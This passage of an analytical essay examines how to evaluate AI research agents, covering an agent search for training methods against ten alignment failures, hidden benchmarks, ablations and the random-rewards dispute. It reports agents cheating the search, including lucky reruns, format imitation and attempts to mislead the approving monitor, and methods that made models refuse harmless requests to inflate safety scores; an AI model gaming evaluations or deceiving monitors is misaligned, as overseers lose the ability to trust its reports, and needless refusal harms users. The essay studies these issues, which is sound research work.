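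Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour during the search. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

gap closed = (score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

They combined these figures with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n values and takes the nth root. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scores 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. If performance on any benchmark fails to improve, the combined score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by working only on the easiest one.

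The agents had the names of the scored benchmarks but none of their items. They submitted trained models, and a separate evaluator returned the scores. Another benchmark for each behaviour stayed hidden in a user account whose files the agents had no permission to read. A monitoring model checked each method's code before training and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

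| Behaviour | Gap closed on scored benchmarks | Hidden benchmark | Larger model (relative size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Text adventures where unethical choices earn points | Qwen 4B (2.0) |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive | Gemma 9B (4.5) |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Tasks that involve using software tools | Qwen 4B (2.0) |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unseen family of jailbreaks | Olmo 7B (1.8) |
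| Social bias | 60% | Stories about two people, with new occupations | Phi 14B (2.0) |
| Privacy violation | 57% | European privacy law, from a scored benchmark | Phi 14B (3.7) |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games from a scored benchmark | Phi 14B (4.7) |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources | Llama 8B (2.7) |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | Phi 14B (2.0) |
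| Sycophancy | 26% | Repeated pressure to accept a false premise | Qwen 4B (2.0) |

For all ten behaviours, the method with the best search score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains reappeared when Chen and colleagues trained the larger models. In four cases the larger model also came from a different family, which makes it less likely that the method depended on a peculiarity of the original model. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than a commercial model.

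The last test used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One language model invents a situation that might provoke the behaviour and talks to the trained model for one, three or five turns. A judge model then rates the worst moment from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every behaviour and conversation length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge, so any blind spot would affect both roles.

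### One benchmark was not enough

Chen and colleagues tested whether the variety of benchmarks mattered by giving one team of agents a single prompt-injection benchmark to optimise. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method made the model worse on a second prompt-injection benchmark (−11.9% of the gap closed) and barely changed its performance on a third (2.0%).

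Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team optimising a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on its own team's benchmark. They then tested each team's winner on three related benchmarks that the team had not optimised, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

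These teams also found that they could easily raise their scores by making models refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. A model that refuses everything looks safe on a benchmark made up of harmful requests because it complies with none of them. Methods that produced such models failed a separate check on harmless requests, where some models answered as few as 6%. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed an average of 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for the accepted ones. Fresh harmful requests wouldn't have exposed the problem, because a model that refuses everything would refuse those too.

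The failures on related benchmarks make the main results more convincing because they show that the new benchmarks differed enough for a narrow method to fail. Four teams are too few to determine how many benchmarks an agent needs.

The search scores on several benchmarks predicted the audit results well only up to a point. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different positions in the ranking. The untrained model scored 7.5 on the deception audit, where lower is safer. A method near the middle of the ranking reduced this to 5.4, and the winner reduced it to 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method reduced the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner reduced it to 2.1. The gains in search score between the middle of the ranking and the top may have come largely from fitting the scored benchmarks, or they may have brought improvements too small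 for 100 audits per method to detect.

### What the comparisons leave out

Beating an untrained model shows that a training method helps, but a standard method from the literature might help as much. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed one published approach, which would have been an obvious baseline for the hidden benchmark.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours per idea. According to Anthropic's summary, agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average across several runs, while human proposals closed 20%. But the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores, and the researchers could not. The agents' figure for each behaviour is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the comparison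 as a direct contest. It also uses the benchmarks the agents had optimised for, so it doesn't show whose methods transfer better.

Chen and colleagues also used the hidden benchmark to choose between methods. Before the audits and the tests on larger models, they took the leading methods for each behaviour and kept the one with the best hidden score. This doesn't affect the finding that the top-ranked method beat the untrained model in all ten cases, because they had picked that method by its search score. The results on larger models are biased, though probably only slightly, because those tests reused the hidden benchmark. If three methods were equally good and the benchmark had 200 items, picking the best would inflate its score by about three points at most. The audits are the cleanest of the tests because they played no part in the choice.

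The claim in Anthropic's summary that the agents' fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" is the least secure. The check covered general knowledge (300 questions), school maths (200) and following instructions (200). A method failed only if its 95% interval on one of these lay entirely below the untrained model's. Chen and colleagues calculate that a method could drop by roughly 11 to 13 points without failing. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them, and the maths score fell by 10 points for the reward-hacking method.

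Any one of these drops could be chance, but it is hard to explain all ten that way. If drops and rises were equally likely, ten drops out of ten would happen about once in a thousand times, although the ten checks reused the same prompts and so aren't fully independent. A more sensitive check was possible without more data. Both models answered the same 200 prompts, so the paired formula for frozen methods applies. If the two models differed on 20% of the prompts, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.2 / 200), or 3.2 points, and a drop of a little over six points would have been significant.

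Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data targeting all ten behaviours at once for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the agent had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Here the agent was optimising directly for the Petri audit, so the 65% is a search score, and they report no separate hidden test for it.

### Cheating in the search

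After the searches, Chen and colleagues used language models to examine the agents' records, including their written reasoning. They confirmed cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor that approved the code. Some attempts fell into more than one category.

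Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its behaviour, and none became a reported method. The one that did was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. The hidden benchmark is a good defence against lucky reruns. Imitating a format is harder to catch when the hidden items use the same format, as they probably do in the tests of power seeking and privacy, where the hidden items came from a scored benchmark.

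The 2.4% includes only what the monitors found. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that they found most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to appear in its reasoning. An agent that cheated without writing down its intentions would be harder to find.

### When a retest fails

A method can fail on a new task because the original gain came from overfitting, because the method works only on a narrow range of problems, or because the replicator set it up badly. Two further experiments help to tell these apart:

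| Explanation | Gain on fresh items from the original task | Gain on the new task after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the original scores | Disappears | Still absent |
| Narrow range | Remains | Still absent |
| Poor adaptation | Remains | Appears |

The size of the original gain can sometimes rule out luck. Lucky scoring on a few hundred items might explain a gain of several points, but not how one method closed 70.9% of the gap on a prompt-injection benchmark. That method's gain was probably real but limited to tasks in that benchmark's style. The second weak-to-strong method also appears to work only on a narrow range of tasks, since it failed on code even though Wen and colleagues had allowed new settings.

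Poor adaptation, which Wen and colleagues suspect in their trial on Claude Sonnet 4, is harder to rule out because there is always another setting to try. Before moving to a new task, a replicator should reproduce the gain on the original one. If the gain doesn't reappear, the replicator's code may be wrong, or the method may never have been stable. In another of Lange and colleagues' projects, agents tuned the training of a maths model so aggressively that the training sometimes broke down when the researchers simply reran it.

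Whether to repair a failed method depends on what the evaluator is testing. An agent in DiscoBench that hard-codes the size of its discovery images has failed to deliver a general method, and Goldie and colleagues are right to count that against the agent. An evaluator who wants to know whether the agent's loss function is good should correct the line and rerun the method.

A replicator who tries several repairs and reports the best one needs to confirm the result on another new task, fixing the settings, or the procedure for choosing them, in advance.

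## What sequestered scores say about why a method works

Research agents usually explain their methods as well as testing them. The explanation can be wrong even if the method passes every retest, because a score on hidden data depends on what the method does, not on why its inventor thinks it works. All four combinations of transfer and explanation occur:

| | Explanation right | Explanation wrong or doubtful |
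|---|---|---|
| Gain transfers | Self-distillation against sycophancy | Batch normalization |
| Gain does not transfer | A Fourier transform with special routines | Random rewards as a way to teach maths |

In the study of ten alignment failures, the best sycophancy method also helped on a hidden benchmark and a larger model. Chen and colleagues credit most of its gain to self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs in a more favourable setting. Searches that excluded self-distillation did much worse, so their explanation is probably right.

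Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a neural network during training, and it helps with a wide range of networks. Its inventors said it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of those signals as training proceeds. The method's repeated success on new networks did not reveal any problem with this explanation. But Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, point out that the original paper never specified how to measure these changes, and that later work suggests the explanation may be wrong.

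The special routines in GPT-5.5's Fourier transform program explain why it is fast at three sizes and slow at a fourth. Random rewards raised the maths scores of one family of language models, though they can't have taught the models any maths. Most other families gained little or got worse.

### How much a successful retest adds

Bayes' rule shows how far a result should change someone's belief in an explanation E. After a result R, the probability of E is

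P(E | R) = P(R | E) × P(E) / [P(R | E) × P(E) + P(R | not E) × P(not E)]

Suppose a reader gives an agent's explanation a 30% chance of being right. The reader expects the method to transfer 80% of the time if the explanation is right, but still 60% of the time if it is wrong, because a real gain often carries over whatever its cause. An ablation of the component that supposedly produces the gain separates the two cases better, because the reader expects the gain to disappear 90% of the time if the explanation is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong.

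| Result | Chance if the explanation is right | Chance if it is wrong | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gain transfers | 80% | 60% | 36% |
| The gain does not transfer | 20% | 40% | 18% |
| The ablation removes the gain | 90% | 20% | 66% |
| The ablation leaves the gain | 10% | 80% | 5% |

These percentages are illustrative. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two chances, which is 1.33 for a successful transfer and 4.5 for a successful ablation. Five successful retests would raise the belief to 64% if they were independent evidence, but they rarely are. If the method works for some other reason, that reason will probably help on the fifth task as it did on the first.

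A retest is much more informative when the rival explanations predict failure. If the chance of transfer were 20% instead of 60% when the proposed explanation is wrong, one success would raise belief in that explanation from 30% to 63%. The evaluator therefore has to know the rival explanations before choosing the new task.

### An older problem

People published doubtful explanations long before agents wrote papers. Lipton and Steinhardt describe four bad habits in machine-learning research, two of which concern claims about why a method works. One of these two is presenting speculation as explanation. For example, a paper published after the batch normalization paper called it "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to train. Steinhardt admits that he once wrote that high-dimensional data give attackers more room, though he had not run an experiment on dimensionality.

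The other habit is failing to find out where a gain comes from. Authors often propose several changes together, although one of them may produce the whole improvement. In language modelling, researchers credited new network designs with a series of published gains that had come from better tuning. When Melis and colleagues tuned the old and new designs equally well, the best results came from the LSTM, which had hardly changed since 1997.

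Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that reviewers encourage this by rewarding technical novelty. An agent that optimises a score has a different reason to pile up changes, since removing a component that has no effect doesn't improve the score. Chen and colleagues found that, for all ten behaviours, their agents' methods became more complex as the search went on. More complex methods also scored higher, but mostly because they came later. Among methods from the same stage of a search, the relationship between complexity and score weakened or reversed.

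### Training on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed how wrong people can be about why a method scores well. They studied a common way of improving a language model's reasoning, in which the model attempts maths problems, a program rewards correct answers, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. They replaced the reward with progressively worse ones and kept everything else the same. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

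| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip contain no information about maths, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The training problems came from a separate collection, so the usual precautions would not have revealed a problem. Someone who invented a new reward, froze the trained model and scored it once on MATH-500 could have reported a gain of 20 points and offered an explanation of how the reward teaches reasoning. Results on two other sets of competition problems, AMC and AIME 2024, would have supported the claim. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3.

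Retesting on other models contradicted that explanation. Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight more models, including Llama and OLMo models from other developers. Correct rewards still helped several of these, but spurious rewards mostly left the Llama and OLMo models unchanged or made them worse. They also tried two published methods that use very little supervision. Both worked as well as correct rewards on Qwen models but often had no effect on the others.

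Results on newly written questions had been a weaker warning sign. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. The contest has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. A researcher could easily have attributed the small gain to harder questions or bad luck.

### Rival explanations for the same gain

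Shao and colleagues begin their own explanation with the training algorithm, GRPO. It samples several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group average. When the rewards are coin flips, these comparisons average out to zero. But GRPO also clips its updates, which limits how far a token's probability can rise relative to its old value. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise by 10 percentage points if it starts at 50%, but by only 0.2 points if it starts at 1%. Clipping can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

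Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, even though it couldn't run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training on random rewards, over 90% of its answers contained code.

To test whether the code mattered, Shao and colleagues forced every answer to begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. With no training at all, this raised the model's score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, as one would expect if only the Qwen maths models had learned to use code well. Two further experiments were less tidy:

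- When answers containing Python could no longer earn a reward, the gain from rewarding the format disappeared. The gain from rewarding wrong answers remained on MATH-500 and shrank on harder problems.
- When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer improved the score reliably, though separate runs rose or fell by chance.

Code is therefore part of the explanation for Qwen, but some other behavior must also contribute. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the first version of the paper, but in the revised abstract of February 2026 they present the clipping bias as the explanation.

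Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, arguing that Qwen had memorised the test. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark released in May 2025, Qwen completed none. They then trained and tested the model on freshly generated arithmetic problems, where correct rewards steadily improved its performance and random rewards did not.

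Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards only helped Qwen recall memorised answers. The memorisation is beyond reasonable doubt, but the arithmetic experiment is less decisive because long calculations are a different kind of problem from those in MATH-500, as well as newer. A habit that helps with word problems might not help with calculations. Wu and colleagues also found that the standard chat format had lowered the untrained model's score, so much of the apparent gain only restored the accuracy the model had without that format.

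Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that neither account is a complete explanation. They calculate that the clipping bias is too small to be a useful training signal, and they report that random rewards also improve Llama models, which memorisation by Qwen can't explain. In their view, rewarding wrong answers during training harms a stronger model less because more of its answers are right to begin with.

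*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tests that last idea by changing only the model. It trains two versions of one OLMo model, saved shortly before and after a change in its training data, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The outcomes still differed. Since the same number of correct answers happened to earn a reward in both cases, the difference must come from the models themselves.

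More than a year after the original result, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and describes it as unresolved, because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The retest on Llama and OLMo was enough to reject the idea that rising scores mean the reward is informative. It could not show why scores rose on Qwen, because clipping, memorisation and model strength are all compatible with a gain on Qwen and none on most other models.

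### Ablations with equal tuning

As with any baseline, the version without the component needs as much tuning as the full method. Suppose an agent tunes the learning rate for a new loss function, and accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. If the agent then restores the old loss but keeps that learning rate, accuracy might return to 80%, and the new loss would seem to account for the whole gain. But if a better learning rate brings the old loss to 83.5%, the new loss accounts for only half a percentage point. Melis and colleagues found this mistake in language modelling.

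Removing components one at a time can also mislead. If two components do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless. Testing every combination avoids this but takes 2^k training runs for k components, not counting repeats. For the two changes that the water-tank agent made in one step, only two more runs would fill in the missing combinations: the large network with the old algorithm, and the small network with the new one. An evaluator can also separate the effects by limiting each search to one type of change, as the molecular study did.

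Chen and colleagues took a similar approach to sycophancy. They reran the whole search under different restrictions to test whether the gains came from the training objective or the training data. The agents proposed at least 150 methods in each search, so they could adapt the rest of a method to what the restrictions allowed.

| Objectives allowed | Data allowed | Gap closed by the best method |
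|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | Public text, unaltered | 6.0% |
| Imitating examples | Any permitted data | 4.5% |
| Imitating examples and self-distillation | Any permitted data | 18.7% |
| Any | Any permitted data | 26.4% |

Self-distillation here means training the model so that its output probabilities for a question with pressure from the user match those for the same question without the pressure. Allowing self-distillation closed about two thirds of the gap between the second row and the last. Much of the rest seems to come from steering, which alters the model's internal signals so that it produces better answers to learn from.

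Each row is a single search, so the difference between 4.5% and 6.0% may be chance, but the jump to 18.7% is too large to dismiss as chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective matters and the data do not. The experiment supports the claim about the objective better than the claim about the data. Freer data did not help when the model could only imitate examples, but no search combined self-distillation with unaltered public text, so the data might matter a good deal with an objective that can use them.

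Lipton and Steinhardt warn that an ablation is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method. It can show that a component is needed without showing what the component does. A network might get worse without batch normalization whether or not batch normalization works by reducing covariate shift.

### Swapping in something inert

Removing a component often changes several things at once. For example, a network without an extra module also has fewer parameters and does less computation. Replacing the module with an inert one of the same size keeps both constant. If the gain remains after the replacement, the module's intended function didn't cause it.

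The coin-flip reward is an inert replacement of this kind. It keeps the training problems, the algorithm and the number of steps, and removes only the information in the reward. A new reward that adds 22 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score therefore does little better than a coin flip. Prompts need the same control, because Shao and colleagues found that meaningless placeholder text could improve the untrained model's score considerably. A researcher who credits a gain to carefully worded instructions should also test irrelevant instructions of the same length.

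A swap can also catch shortcuts that still work on new test items, such as the most-common-answer rule in the weak-to-strong experiment. An evaluator could have shuffled the weak teacher's labels and rerun the method. The score would have stayed the same, showing that the method didn't use the teacher. This check doesn't require new data or a theory about which shortcut the agent might have found.

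### Predicting failures in advance

A useful explanation of why a method works lets researchers predict where it should stop working. If Qwen's gains come from writing code, they should disappear in models that write code badly. If Qwen is instead recalling problems it saw in training, the gains should disappear on problems written after its training ended. A correct prediction is much stronger evidence when the researcher committed to it before seeing the results, because almost any results can be explained afterwards.

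An evaluator who holds sequestered tasks could organise this as follows:

1. The agent freezes its method and its explanation.
2. The evaluator describes several new conditions without releasing their data.
3. The agent predicts for each condition whether the gain will appear and roughly how large it will be.
4. The evaluator records a cryptographic fingerprint of the predictions and runs the method.

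Someone who flipped a coin to predict success or failure in six conditions would get all six right 1.6% of the time, but that is too easy a standard to beat because some conditions are obviously harder than others. A better comparison is a second forecaster who sees the method's earlier scores and the descriptions of the new conditions but not the explanation. If that forecaster does just as well, the explanation has added nothing. Some of the conditions should also be ones where rival explanations predict different results, because otherwise the results can't distinguish between them.

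This takes more runs than an ordinary retest, because the evaluator has to include conditions in which the method ought to fail. Those runs don't help show that the method is good, so an agent rewarded only for high scores has no reason to propose them.

### Mini-papers written before the results

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues used part of this procedure. Before training a model, each agent had to write a "mini-paper" about its method, which covered the motivation, at least five related works, the training objective, the data and the settings, but no results. The system froze the text under a permanent identifier and published it unchanged next to the score, so an agent couldn't rewrite its reasons once it knew how the method had done.

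A monitoring model also compared the mini-paper with the code. It rejected the method if the code differed materially from the paper, or if the paper omitted a detail needed to reproduce the run. Any edit to approved code required a new check. These rules would have disallowed the undisclosed dataset changes that Luo and colleagues found in The AI Scientist v2, provided the monitor noticed them.

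The check shows that the description matches the program, but not that the program works for the stated reason. For example, the best method against deception trains a model on pairs of passages that differ only in whether a planted statement is true. The model learns to correct the false statement and continue from the true one. According to the mini-paper, this forces the model to respond to truth, whereas training on false statements alone would teach it to contradict anything added to the prompt.

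A researcher could easily test that prediction by dropping the true passages, retraining the model and counting how often it contradicts true statements. The method's success on a hidden benchmark and a larger model can't replace this test. The best human proposal for the same behaviour didn't use those matched pairs, but it also trained the model to keep to its own honest answers under pressure, so this shared idea might account for much of the gain.

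Every scored method came with a motivation, and selecting the highest scorer makes its motivation stand out. Freezing the text prevents an agent from inventing an explanation afterwards, but readers may still believe the one that happened to accompany the best score. The mini-papers would be more informative with an extra section listing a component whose removal should eliminate the gain and a condition in which the method should fail. Lipton and Steinhardt praise the paper that introduced dropout, another training technique, for keeping its speculation in a section labelled "Motivation". Readers should treat that section of a mini-paper as speculation too.

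### Withholding a finding

An evaluator can also withhold a conclusion from the agent instead of a set of labels. The agent gets a research question whose answer the evaluator already knows, runs its own experiments and reports what it found. This tests whether the agent can reach a correct explanation, which a score on hidden labels does not.

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) turns published studies of how language models behave into 30 such tasks. In one, the agent has to find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The published study found that accuracy is highest when the information is at the beginning or end, and lowest when it is in the middle. The agent receives the question and the datasets, but not the experimental design or the conclusion.

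A language model splits the agent's conclusion and the published one into single claims and matches them. Precision P is the share of the agent's claims that agree with the paper, and recall R is the share of the paper's claims that the agent found. The final score combines them:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

The best of four agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7 out of 100. The agents date from August 2025, so this score is weak evidence of how current ones would perform. Most of the errors came from planning the experiment or drawing the conclusion, not from writing or running code.

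One task was to test whether a language model's medical predictions depend on a patient's race. The original researchers first removed every sign of race from the clinical notes, then added back a single label and compared the predictions. All four agents added labels to notes that still contained other clues about race, so they failed to make the kind of controlled comparison that an ablation requires. Two scored zero and none scored above 34.2.

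If a task's answer is a published finding, the model may have read the paper during training. Wang and colleagues compared tasks published before and after two models' training data ended, at three levels of difficulty, and found no consistent advantage for the older ones. On medium tasks, GPT-5 scored 44.5 on older papers and 23.1 on newer ones, but on hard tasks it scored 22.6 and 31.0. Each group had only one to eight papers, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. The agents could also have searched for the papers online, though the researchers saw no sign of this in the logs. Running real experiments offers some protection, but the grade depends on the conclusion, and an agent that remembers the answer can read it into ambiguous results.

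The method also treats the published finding as right and complete, so an agent that discovers something true but different loses points. But Wang and colleagues classed only 4.5% to 10.9% of the unmatched claims as plausible alternatives, and most of the others contradicted the paper or missed the question.

### Shadow evaluations

Using unpublished papers removes the risk that a model has already read the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a tabular model has learned from. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work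 as if reviewing it for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 of credit for the language model, further credit for graphics processors, and open access to the web. The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues identify five failure modes:

- **Poor judgement of what counts as good research.** The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings.
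- **Uncreative responses to problems.** When AI reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims.
- **Ineffective backtracking.** Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never started again from a different idea.
- **Poor awareness of resources.** Both left more than half of their language-model credit unspent. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five.
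- **Instruction drift.** The agents acknowledged rules on exploration time and paper length early on and later ignored them. Both papers exceeded the page limit.

The agents' engineering was much better. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Checking the numbers alone would therefore have revealed little wrong, but the reviewers objected to what the agents concluded from them. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, argued that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called that step "a huge leap".

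Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own answers in mind. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had most of the same problems, although that agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. The researchers plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. The result is reasonable evidence about these agents in mid-2026, but it can't show how often a current agent would fail.

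A larger comparison suggests that the gap between predicting and explaining extends beyond those two projects. *EurekaBench* (2026) covers 26 long tasks in fields from neuroscience to plasma physics. It grades both how accurately an agent's proposed mechanism predicts data and which scientific insights follow from it. The strongest agents predicted about as well as human scientists, but their mechanisms yielded far fewer of the 306 expected insights, a difference that prediction scores alone would not have shown.

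### When a method needs no explanation

An engineer might reply that it doesn't matter why a method works, as long as it does. Batch normalization was useful for years while its explanation was in doubt, and a method that improves results on all 29 new tasks will probably improve them on a thirtieth, whatever the reason.

The reply is right when the new uses resemble the tested ones and the user can measure the result. A team that trains image classifiers can try batch normalization on its own data, compare the accuracy with and without it, and drop it if it doesn't help. A wrong explanation does the team no harm, because the team tests the method each time. For a method of this kind, money is usually better spent on more varied retests than on ablations.

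It is weaker when someone wants to build on the method. A researcher who believes in internal covariate shift may spend months on a technique that reduces it further, with no benefit. Someone who wants a version that needs less compute has to know which components to keep. The 29 successes also provide little evidence about conditions unlike any of those tested. No one could have used results on Qwen models of several sizes to predict what would happen on Llama.

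The reply fails when the user can't measure the result, as with weak-to-strong training. Researchers can test that method only on problems with known answers, but they intend to use it on problems without them. To rely on it there, they need a reason to think that whatever makes it work on the tested problems will also be present in the others. They would have to test that reason on problems whose answers they can check, by running ablations and predicting where the method will fail.
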